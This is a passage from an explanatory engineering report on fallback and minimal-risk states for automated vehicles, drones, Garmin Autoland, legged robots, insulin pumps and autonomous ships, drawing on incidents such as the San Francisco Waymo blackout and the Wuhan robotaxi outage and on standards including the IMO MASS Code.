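A yearly total can hide one very bad stop among many short ones. A fleet might still meet its limit even if one car stood in a tunnel for six hours, so it seems sensible to cap the length of any single stop as well, at least where standing is very dangerous.

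### Stay, rejoin or limp away

Kröger and Brettin examined what happens after the stop. For five of their nearly 30 causes, they built "scenario trees" in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Each tree starts from a cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until every branch reaches an end state.

In most of the cases, the car could begin its manoeuvre safely and reach its stopping place. In some, it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or went beyond what it was designed to do. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The trees don't include probabilities, so they show what can happen but not how often.

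The remote operator has to work out what is happening inside and outside the car, check whether the cause has gone, plan a way back into traffic and watch the car after it moves off. The operator may also have to calm the passengers or switch off the automation. This work may come suddenly after hours with nothing to do, and perhaps while other cars are waiting. Kröger and Brettin think errors are rather likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

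The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or have it drive slowly to a better place to stop. Moving it creates new risks. The link to the operator may drop partway, a damaged car may swerve into the next lane, and drivers who expect a stationary car may not react when it moves.

By the earlier formula, moving is better if its risk is smaller than the difference between the two hourly risks multiplied by the *remaining* waiting time. If driving from the lane to the shoulder with a damaged sensor carries a risk of 0.0001, the car should move only if it would otherwise wait more than about 67 minutes. If a tow truck is half an hour away, the car should stay where it is. The time it has already waited makes no difference, although an operator who has watched it for an hour may well feel a need to act.

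Even a car that has recovered completely may be better off waiting. A car that pulled over because of heavy rain still has to merge from a standstill into fast traffic after the rain stops, and Kröger and Brettin accept that an operator may reasonably decide against this. They also describe a situation in which staying and moving are both unacceptable, and warn that the choice could have legal consequences for the operator.

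### Who may restart the car

These are the rules on leaving a minimal risk condition, as Kröger and Brettin report them:

| Source | Who can end the stop |
|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The car may leave after its own self-checks, an on-board operator or a remote operator (or a combination) confirms that the cause has gone |
| German rules | The remote operator checks the manoeuvres that the car proposes and accepts one, or suggests another if the car asks for it |
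| Swiss rules | The remote operator likewise approves a proposed manoeuvre, but if the car cannot move itself, only a driver on site may move it |
| ISO 23793-1 | Resuming operation always requires human interaction with the system |

The EU regulation leaves the detailed procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. Kröger and Brettin found nothing in these rules about what to do if the cause persists and somebody has to remove the car. They also found nothing about partial failures, such as a car that drives normally but has lost its backup power supply. The rules contain no criteria for deciding whether that car may drive to a garage.

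The ISO requirement creates a circular problem because recovery often depends on the same human interaction whose failure caused the stop. A remote operator cannot restart a car that stopped because it lost its link to the operator, nor can a driver who has fainted restart the car that stopped as a result.

Somebody then has to go to the car. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a "field operator", who drives the car manually until the automation can take over, or removes the car if it is defective. The recovery time then depends on the field operator's distance from the car and on the traffic, which the stopped car may be making worse.

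The EU text avoids some of this by allowing self-checks. A car that regains its link could confirm the connection and drive on. The argument for requiring a human is that a self-check relies on the same sensors and software that may be at fault. The Cruise car in San Francisco assessed its own collision wrongly and would presumably have passed a self-check based on the same mistake.

A reasonable compromise would let the car restart by itself after causes that are external and easy to verify, such as a lost link, and require a person after a collision or an internal fault. The rules could also treat leaving a live lane differently from resuming the trip, because a car that is fit to move 30 metres to the kerb may not be fit to carry passengers across town.

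### The San Francisco power cut

The calculations so far treat each stop as a separate event and assume the resolving rate stays the same however many cars need help. That assumption failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025) and traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo robotaxis turned on their hazard lights and stopped before intersections. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

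According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when it had far fewer cars. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

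Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out by noon. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and responses took longer. Because the cars are designed to wait for an answer, some stood at dark intersections until they got one. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so cars wait only seconds. If an outage raises requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute and reaches 600 after an hour. A car that joins at that point waits half an hour. Even if requests then fall back to normal, the assistants need another hour to clear the queue.

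The real queue may have been worse than a simple calculation would show. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answered could matter as much as their speed. Clearing the fifth car in a line does not help until someone clears the first. He suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, though he says he is speculating.

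Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which could have cut cars off from their assistants. Waymo itself gives the backlog as the cause.

At a hearing in January, Waymo declined to reveal how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It published the figures three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the area affected by the blackout and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car manually. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

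The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because risk depends on how long the cars stand in the street. If those stops had lasted 3 minutes each and the remaining 4% had lasted an hour each, the 4% would have made up almost half of the total standing time. Waymo did not publish the durations. Its detailed reports to the state regulator would show them, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), but Waymo claims confidentiality for those reports, so the city cannot calculate the actual share. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, roughly estimates that a robotaxi delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve on average. Her estimate is available here only third-hand, from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

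The waiting cars may not have been in a fallback state. ISO excludes temporary stops within the operational design domain from its definition of a minimal risk manoeuvre, and a car waiting for an answer at a dark traffic light could fall under that exclusion. According to Smith, a system that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3 and not level 4. If a developer regards the wait as normal operation, nobody may have assessed how long it can safely last.

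### Blocked emergency vehicles

The city's records contain clearer evidence of harm than the 2023 incidents did. The filing by SFMTA, made on behalf of the city's emergency services too, lists three cases in which Waymo cars affected the fire department that day:

- At 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units.
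- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- After a fire call at 5:32 pm, a Waymo car fully blocked a street and held up one of the responding units. A dispatcher who phoned Waymo for help was still on hold at 5:53 pm.

Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor had to text Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck on Grant Avenue. The city did not report whether any of the delays led to injuries. Waymo said its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours. The substation case also casts some doubt on that statement, although the car there may have stopped for another reason.

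A hotline meant to shorten a stop is of little use if the event that stops the cars also overloads it. Dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

Suspending the service did not end the problem quickly either. The city counted 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six the Saturday before, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Empty cars still had to drive back, probably through many of the same dark intersections. Seven of the incidents involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

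The city concedes that it cannot fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut in its records. The records probably also miss many cases, because staff had more urgent work than filing reports. First responders documented moving stranded cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two. According to a hearing summary from the county transportation authority, SFCTA, the city and Waymo agree that operators rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

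Waymo says that it now has alerts for sudden surges in requests and can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests there. This should help in the next power cut, but it would help less in an earthquake that damages roads and phone networks together. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and are tested in joint exercises. That seems right, because doubling a fleet without adding assistants and recovery crews can make every car's fallback less safe, even if the cars are unchanged.

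### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

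A Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific cause, which the authorities have not confirmed. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours before traffic police arrived. If that explanation is correct, the cars behaved as designed, but the fallback was still a bad one. Stopping on the spot might be tolerable for one car for five minutes, but these stops lasted far longer because a hundred cars needed rescuing.

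The Straits Times reported in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* that China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles and that Baidu's service in Wuhan had also been suspended. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that the authorities were allowing robotaxis again by July.

According to 凤凰网科技, a draft Chinese national standard completed in June requires the driving system to find a reasonable course of action with its own on-board equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. It may not leave the problem to remote staff. A car that met this requirement could leave the ring road before stopping, and its passengers could wait two hours at the side of a quiet street.

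## Systems for which stopping is dangerous

A robotaxi that stops on an elevated ring road is in a bad place, but it can stay there until somebody comes. For some other systems, switching off itself causes harm. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, a two-legged robot falls over without power, and an insulin pump that stops cuts off the constant supply a person with type 1 diabetes needs.

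| | Aircraft | Balancing robot | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it switches off | It comes down, within seconds if it is a small drone with rotors | It falls over in about two seconds | Blood sugar rises, and serious illness can follow within hours |
| Usual fallback | A preset flight procedure or an automatic landing | Sitting down, then cutting the power | A preset dose |
| What must still work | Flight controls, navigation, electrical power and usually an engine | Leg motors, balance control and battery for a few seconds | Pump, insulin supply, clock and alarm |
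| Risk that remains | Other traffic, terrain, and running out of fuel or battery | A fault in the legs makes it fall anyway | The preset dose may be wrong that day |

### Uncrewed aircraft that lose their link

If a quadcopter's motors stop at a height of 120 m, it hits the ground after roughly five seconds. An aeroplane can glide without its engine, but something still has to steer it. When the radio link fails, however, the aircraft often still works and has only lost contact with its operator. Operators therefore load a lost-link procedure before take-off, of which there are five basic types.

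| Procedure | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold (circle at an agreed point) | The link will probably come back soon | The fuel or battery runs down |
| Return to the launch site | The way back is clear and short | Headwind, terrain or traffic on the way |
| Continue along the planned route | Controllers have already cleared the route, and the aircraft can land by itself at the end | The aircraft may fly further from anyone who could help |
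| Land at once | Open ground is close by | People, power lines or water at the landing place |
| End the flight, by parachute or a deliberate crash in an empty area | The aircraft may otherwise leave its permitted area | It destroys the aircraft and may hit whatever is below |

Operators often combine these. An aircraft might circle for ten minutes in case the link returns, then fly home, and end the flight only if it strays outside its permitted area.

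None of the five procedures is always best. Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 15 m/s flies 6 km with a 5 m/s wind behind it. The flight out takes five minutes, and the flight back against the wind takes ten. If the link fails at the far end and the battery has eight minutes left, returning home is the wrong procedure, and the drone needs a landing place on the way.

If an aircraft works out its best option only when the link fails, air traffic controllers will have difficulty keeping other aircraft clear of it. A controller can't give instructions to a lost-link aircraft and can only move other traffic out of its way. At 100 knots, the aircraft covers about 62 km in 20 minutes, and a controller who doesn't know its plan has to allow for it being anywhere within that distance. If the controller knows the route, only a corridor has to be cleared.

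Controllers therefore need to know the procedure in advance. American flight authorisations have told operators to avoid turning back or changing altitude unexpectedly after losing the link, and to leave controllers enough time to coordinate. The aircraft can also transmit transponder code 7400, which shows controllers that it has lost its link. If the radio fails in cloud on a crewed aircraft, the pilot likewise generally keeps to the route the controller last assigned, even if a shorter one is available.

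Under the best-effort meaning of "safe", an aircraft picks the lowest-risk option for itself, but this may increase the total risk because its choice surprises everyone nearby. A somewhat worse procedure that everyone expects is usually better, at least in busy airspace. Over an empty sea, there is much less reason to prefer it.

### Automatic landing

A system can also make its choice predictable by announcing it. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed its Autoland system for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. Autoland takes control, chooses an airport, radios its destination to air traffic control, and lands. Anyone on board can start it with a button. According to The Air Current, it can also start automatically, for example after sustained use of Emergency Descent Mode, which takes the aircraft down when cabin pressure is too low.

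Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, and the pilots were conscious throughout. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* gives the operator's account. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. Both pilots put on their oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the system flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it.

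On the way, Autoland wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said that the crew had decided to leave the system on and monitor it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were flying in cloud over mountains with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the pressure had gone. He also cited the system's "all-or-nothing" design, which meant the pilots had to accept everything it did or take back full control.

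ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. This fits the operator's account that the crew tried to communicate as far as the system allowed. It also explains why people on the ground had little reason to doubt the automatic message.

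Autoland treated the pilots as unconscious, as a car does with a driver who doesn't respond. It could detect the loss of pressure but not whether the pilots were awake. Wrongly assuming that they are unconscious is safer than wrongly assuming that they are awake, because a pilot without oxygen at that height has only a few minutes of clear thinking. The wrong message also did little harm here, since controllers would clear the way for an emergency landing in either case. But a controller who believes that nobody on board can respond may stop trying to reach the crew, so a message such as "no pilot response" would be more accurate and no less useful.

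The landing is good evidence that Autoland can work in bad weather outside a test, but weak evidence about how often it will, since a system that fails half the time has an even chance of succeeding on its first use. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported in mid-October 2026 that this was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency. The case for trusting Autoland therefore rests mainly on its certification testing.

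Nobody has yet used the automatic system from start to finish for the emergency it was mainly built for, in which the pilot can no longer fly. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports on one such emergency in 2024, when the pilot of a King Air C90A died of a cardiac arrest during a flight and the passenger landed the plane safely. The best argument for the automatic system is that few passengers could count on doing that.

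A drone's operator can choose its lost-link route and landing place before take-off, when there is time to check them, but Autoland has to choose an airport during the emergency. It therefore needs more information, such as runway data, terrain and weather, and it has to notify others by radio during the flight instead of in advance. If the radio had failed, the aircraft could still land itself, but others would not be warned.

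### Legged robots and the emergency stop

Factory workers expect a red button to make a machine harmless. Under the usual machinery standards, an emergency stop either cuts the power at once (stop category 0) or brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power (category 1). A category 2 stop, which leaves the power on after the machine has stopped, doesn't qualify as an emergency stop. A legged robot needs powered motors to stay standing, so it can't remain upright after an emergency stop that meets these standards.

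A legged robot balances by making constant small corrections with its joints, so it can fall if it loses power. Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a warehouse robot, is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A rigid post of that height, starting from a one-degree lean, would fall in a little under two seconds, and its top would hit the floor at about 26 km/h. A real robot without power would probably buckle at the knees and fall differently, but its 129 kg would still land on anyone next to it. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

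If a legged robot falls when its power is cut, putting the emergency stop button on its body adds to the danger, because the person pressing it has to stand within reach of the fall. A wireless button lets that person stand clear, but designers usually make it send a continuous signal and treat a loss of the signal as a command to stop. This is sound fail-safe design for a conveyor belt, but if a legged robot stops by simply cutting its power, a few seconds of radio interference could make it fall on somebody.

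The obvious solution is to have the robot sit or kneel before cutting the power, which amounts to a category 1 stop. Digit 5 works roughly this way. It can move around a nearby person, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller triggers these responses if the person gets too close. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, describes this as a range of responses to different kinds of human presence. The aim is to avoid abrupt shutdowns that require a restart.

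Sitting down takes a second or two, and during that time the robot needs power, working legs and a sense of which way is up. If the failure of one of these caused the emergency, the robot may fall anyway. Somebody may also press the stop button because the control software has gone wrong. Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. To sit down, such a robot would need balance control that kept working when the rest of its software didn't. A separate safety controller helps only if it can command a safe descent by itself, or at least reject bad commands from the main computer.

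In some emergencies, a person needs the power off immediately, for example when the robot's arm has pinned somebody against a shelf. One solution would be to release the arms at once and keep the legs powered until the robot is down. Giving the arms and legs different fallbacks seems better than any single rule for the whole robot. However, engineers would need to show that the robot will keep its balance when its arms go limp, perhaps with a 20 kg box in them.

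Other makers try to limit the damage of a fall rather than prevent every fall. Neura Robotics' founder, David Reger, told the newspaper that its 80 kg robot will try to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapse onto itself like an imploding building. If this works, it will reduce the area in which somebody could get hurt. A rigid fall can reach anyone within about 1.8 m, an area of some 10 m². If the collapse stayed within 0.6 m of the robot's centre, a figure assumed here for illustration, it would endanger only about 1 m². However, a person helping the robot with a box would probably be inside even the smaller area.

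Dexmate avoids the problem by giving its robots a heavy wheeled base instead of legs. They stay upright without power, so an ordinary emergency stop works again, but they can't climb stairs. David Brandt, chief technology officer of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, argues in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that a power cut, a defect or a software error can make a balancing robot fall, and that the strictest safety requirements call for redundancy. His company sells a competing kind of machine, but his point about the physics is hard to dispute.

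Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots at industrial sites. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the ISO standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO is trying to fill the gap with ISO 25785-1, whose draft scope covers robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

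Carole Franklin of the American trade body A3 says in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard in about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, in which members comment, and a vote by ISO's member countries has to follow. Until then, a manufacturer can help draft the standard, as Agility does, but can't claim to meet an agreed international requirement for how a balancing robot should stop.

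The draft scope also leaves out many of the robots that people are likely to meet. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover the restaurant robot or any robot in a home. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, even though these depend most on a link to a person. A remotely steered humanoid that falls over when its radio fails would need a different standard.

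Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a good fall either. According to The Robot Report, an IEEE study group wants measurable criteria for stability and standards for how robots respond to a fall. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, including how robots handle hardware failures and falls, while fewer dealt with standards. Some of the knowledge needed for a standard may therefore already exist, even though no one has agreed on the limits it should set.

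### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An automated delivery system measures blood sugar through a sensor under the skin, usually every five minutes, and adjusts how much insulin a small pump delivers. If the sensor fails or its signal drops out, the system can no longer calculate how much insulin the person needs.

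Stopping an insulin pump is dangerous because it normally delivers only fast-acting insulin, which wears off within a few hours. The blood can then turn acidic, a condition called ketoacidosis that can kill. Continuing the last automatic dose is also dangerous. If the sensor fails while the pump is delivering extra insulin after a meal, the pump may keep delivering it until the person's blood sugar falls far too low, which can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness.

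Suppose somebody needs 1 unit of insulin an hour overnight, and every surplus unit eventually lowers their glucose by 3 mmol/L. Their glucose is 8 mmol/L, and they are in serious danger below about 3 mmol/L. The sensor fails for three hours.

| What the pump does | Insulin compared with need | Eventual change in glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 3 units too little | Up by about 9 mmol/L |
| Continues at the last automatic rate of 2 units an hour | 3 units too much | Down by about 9 mmol/L |
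| Delivers a correct preset dose of 1 unit an hour | None | None |
| Delivers a preset dose that is 20% too high | 0.6 units too much | Down by about 1.8 mmol/L |

The numbers are invented and real bodies are less regular, but the pattern is realistic. In the second row, the person would be in danger long before the full drop. The preset dose is rarely exactly right, but it's usually closer than the other two.

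Most systems therefore return to a preset dose, often one that the patient and doctor have programmed to vary by time of day. This fallback has a great advantage over those of cars and robots because it is the older treatment. People used pumps with preset doses for decades before automation, so doctors know the risks fairly well.

The fallback still needs a working pump, battery, insulin supply and clock. It uses the same tube as normal operation, so a blockage stops both and the person needs an injection. The preset dose may also be out of date. Someone who has lost weight during six months of good automatic control might not have noticed that the preset dose is now too high.

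Too much insulin also causes harm faster than too little. It can make a person unconscious within an hour or two, while a short interruption usually does little harm. It therefore makes sense to deliver too little insulin rather than too much for a while. When glucose readings stop, Insulet's Omnipod 5 pump delivers the lower of the programmed dose and its recent automatic dose. Many pumps can also suspend insulin completely when glucose is low, typically for no more than about two hours. Stopping can be a good fallback here if it has a time limit.

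The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 applies to medical devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust a treatment to control it. Broadly, it requires the manufacturer to design a fallback mode for when this automatic control fails, keep the risk of that mode acceptable, and make sure the operator learns of the change. It doesn't prescribe one mode for every device, which is reasonable because the right response for an insulin pump may be wrong for a machine that controls anaesthesia.

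The wider family of standards for medical electrical equipment defines "essential performance", a concept the car standards lack, as a clinical function whose loss or serious degradation would create an unacceptable risk. A manufacturer who identifies insulin delivery as essential performance can't treat a stopped pump as safe merely because it poses no risk of electric shock.

Alerting the operator may not help, because the operator is often the patient and low blood sugar impairs thinking. The patient may be least able to respond to the alarm when it matters most. The King Air pilots would have been in a similar position without their oxygen masks. If a fallback relies on the person in danger, its designers can't assume that person will be able to respond.

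### When the fallback is a reduced service

These machines have one result in common, which follows from the classification by Stolte and colleagues. In their notation, a system has an operability of 0 after a combination of faults *f* if it has lost its function but is still in a safe state. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that losing the function poses an unreasonable risk.
2. A system that has lost the function is then not in a safe state, so *o*(*f*) = −1. A score of 0 is impossible.
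3. The system can therefore be safe after the fault only if it still provides the function, which makes it fail-operational or fail-degraded.

The fallback must therefore keep the system running, usually with reduced service. An insulin pump keeps delivering insulin without automatic adjustments, and an aircraft that has lost its control link stops taking photographs but keeps flying.

The argument applies to particular functions, not to the whole machine. A survey drone's camera can safely switch off when it fails, but its flight control can't. Engineers can save a great deal of money by finding the smallest function whose loss would cause harm, since only the equipment behind that function needs to survive the fault. In a humanoid, that equipment might be the legs but not the hands.

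The result also shows why SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition as "stable" and "stopped" doesn't apply well beyond road vehicles. A parked car is both, but an aircraft circling at an agreed point is stable without having stopped, and a humanoid robot that has stopped and is standing still will fall if its battery runs out. A threshold for acceptable risk works for both the aircraft and the humanoid, as long as it includes how long the condition can last.

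Somebody still has to show that a reduced service is safe enough, though. For example, an aircraft that can still fly but has lost the sensors that keep it clear of other traffic may pose an unreasonable risk in busy airspace.

### Is there always a final safe state?

An engineer might object that the difference is only one of timing, because these systems also have an ordinary safe state and continued service is just the way to reach it. An aircraft is safe once it has landed and stopped, and a robot is safe once it is sitting on the floor.

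That's true of the aircraft and the robot, but it moves the difficulty to the path. When the King Air announced its landing, it was only two miles from the airport and still needed 19 minutes, presumably to lose height and line up with the runway. Everything it needed for flight had to work for all of that time. Suppose that the fallback equipment of several machines fails on average once in 1,000 hours of use:

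| Path to the final state | Time needed | Chance that the equipment fails on the way |
|---|---|---|
| A robot sits down | 2 seconds | 1 in 1.8 million |
| A car brakes from 100 km/h | 7 seconds | 1 in 510,000 |
| The King Air lands | 19 minutes | 1 in 3,200 |
| An airliner flies to an airport three hours away | 3 hours | 1 in 330 |

The King Air would need equipment about 160 times as reliable as the car's to be as likely to complete its fallback. The actual chances of failure may be higher for all of these systems, because whatever caused the first fault may also have damaged the fallback. Airline regulators limit the length of a twin-engine airliner's fallback by restricting how far it may fly from the nearest suitable airport, based on how reliably it can continue on one engine.

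The objection usefully suggests that designers can shorten the path to a safe state instead of making the equipment more reliable. A drone operator can choose a route with more landing places, and a robot maker can build a machine that already crouches when people are near. Dexmate's wheeled base almost eliminates the path.

The objection fails altogether for the insulin pump. Switching it off is safe only if somebody supplies insulin another way, such as with an injection pen. A person then takes over the pump's function, and has to be awake, have the pen within reach and know the right dose. A patient who lives alone and sleeps through the alarm gets only the preset dose, until the insulin in the pump runs out.

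## How a fallback state is specified and kept within reach

"Deliver the preset dose" is therefore an incomplete specification for the pump. It leaves out how long the pump may go on, whom it should alert and what happens when the insulin runs out. For any machine, a usable specification of a fallback state covers nine things:

- the trigger, meaning the event or reading that starts the fallback
- the entry condition, which has to be true for this particular fallback to be the right one
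- the action that takes the system there
- the properties that must hold while it is there
- the maximum duration
- the people to notify
- the exit condition
- the next fallback if this one fails
- the test that would show failure

The trigger starts the fallback, while the entry condition determines whether the system can use a particular fallback state. A lost link may trigger a ship's fallback in any weather, but the ship should hold position only if its thrusters can keep it in place against the wind. If they can't, the ship has to skip that state and go to the next one.

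The condition for leaving a fallback state should usually be stricter than the condition for entering it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a car that counts as outside its domain when the delay on its link exceeds 250 milliseconds. If the delay hovers around that value, the car may repeatedly enter and leave the fallback state. Requiring the delay to stay below 200 milliseconds for two minutes before the car resumes would prevent most of this switching.

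Writing down the test is a good way to check the rest of the specification. The requirement "the ship holds its position safely" can't fail a test because it sets no limit on drift. It could fail if it required the ship to stay within 30 m of a point for 20 minutes in winds up to 10 m/s.

### The IMO code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code with a separate section on fallback states. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions and took effect on 1 July 2026. It is not mandatory, so nearly all of its provisions use the word "should". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version is expected to follow by July 2030 and enter into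 force in January 2032, after countries have gained experience with the current one.

Under the Code, each system on the ship has its own set of limits, called its operational design domain. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which covers its area, weather, traffic and radio coverage, and how people and machines divide the work. Three abnormal states follow from these limits.

| State | Meaning in the Code | Example |
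|---|---|---|
| Degraded | A system has left its design domain, but the ship can still operate within its envelope | One of two radars fails and the other is sufficient |
| Fallback | A predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its envelope | The link fails and the ship anchors |
| Unsafe | The ship is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state because something has failed, or it is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident | The link fails and the ship drifts towards the edge of the channel |

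If the ship goes beyond its fallback states as well, its operator activates a contingency plan, such as sending a tug.

Read literally, these definitions class many ships as unsafe while they are on the way to their fallback state. A ship that needs three minutes to stop after losing its link spends those minutes outside its envelope without having reached a fallback state. The Code partly addresses this period with the term "fallback response", which includes the actions for entering the state, staying in it and recovering from it. Requiring the ship to start its response before it leaves the envelope, when the exit is predictable, would be clearer still.

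Under paragraph 8.4, designers should define the fallback state in advance, along with the conditions and procedures for entering and leaving it, and should be able to test all of this. The fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. A risk assessment should show that the state stops the situation from getting worse. The ship should alert its crew and remote operators when it enters the state.

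Being in a fallback state "should not result in an intolerable risk", so safety here means staying below a threshold of risk. But IMO defines an intolerable risk only as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which gives no numerical limit. The closest thing to a benchmark is the general aim of matching the safety expected of a conventional ship. A ship that has lost its link might be compared with a crewed ship whose engine has failed in the same place.

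Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available "at any time during normal operations". Independence makes it much less likely that the ship will lose all its fallbacks at once. Suppose that holding position and anchoring each fail once in 50 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 2,500 attempts. If half of each one's failures come from a shared power supply, both fail together about once in 100. Under the Code, designers should also consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and a fire in any one compartment linked to the control of the ship should leave it either under control or in a fallback state. In practice, this means keeping the equipment for a fallback outside any compartment whose loss would make that fallback necessary.

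The ship's certificate comes with a record that lists every fallback state and has columns for the entry conditions and the response. If there are several states, the record should also give the order in which the ship tries them. Other chapters of the Code cover notification and testing. Simulations may supplement full-scale tests but should not replace them, and the test plan should include unexpected inputs and inputs that arrive at the wrong time.

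The record has no column for a maximum duration, which is probably its most serious omission. The Code requires enough electrical power to maintain a fallback state but doesn't specify for how long. After a security incident that cuts communication, the ship should be able to stay in its fallback state until somebody restores a secure link. An anchored ship can often do this, but one that holds its position with thrusters will eventually run out of fuel.

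### What the Code requires when the link fails

Chapter 17 covers the connection between the ship and the remote operations centre ashore, from which people control it. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity falls anyway, important data should take priority, so that a command to stop gets through before video. The owner should set separate requirements for each phase of the voyage. A five-second delay, for example, matters much less in mid-ocean than between two breakwaters. A person or system should monitor the link against these requirements, and the response to a poor link includes entering a fallback state "when necessary". The Code gives no figures for delay or signal loss, so each ship's own documents have to set the limits that trigger the fallback state.

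Under chapter 16, a ship whose remote navigation system fails should still be able to operate safely by other means. On a ship with nobody aboard, those means can only be automatic. Any action to avoid a collision should also not create another intolerable risk, such as running aground after turning away from a ferry.

Chapter 18 rightly treats the recovery of a control centre as a separate hazard. A centre that comes back after ten minutes may show its operators an outdated picture, or a second centre may have taken over by then. Only one location should therefore be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should display which location has control.

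A hostile takeover of the link needs a trigger other than silence, because messages may keep arriving on time. The Code's security chapter therefore calls for early detection of a breach and a separate mechanism that cuts off the compromised centre. The ship then enters a fallback state or accepts control from another location, and it should reconnect to the centre only after somebody has confirmed that the centre is secure again. The fallback state may be the same as after an ordinary radio failure, but the condition for leaving it is much stricter.

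### Passages that conflict with these rules

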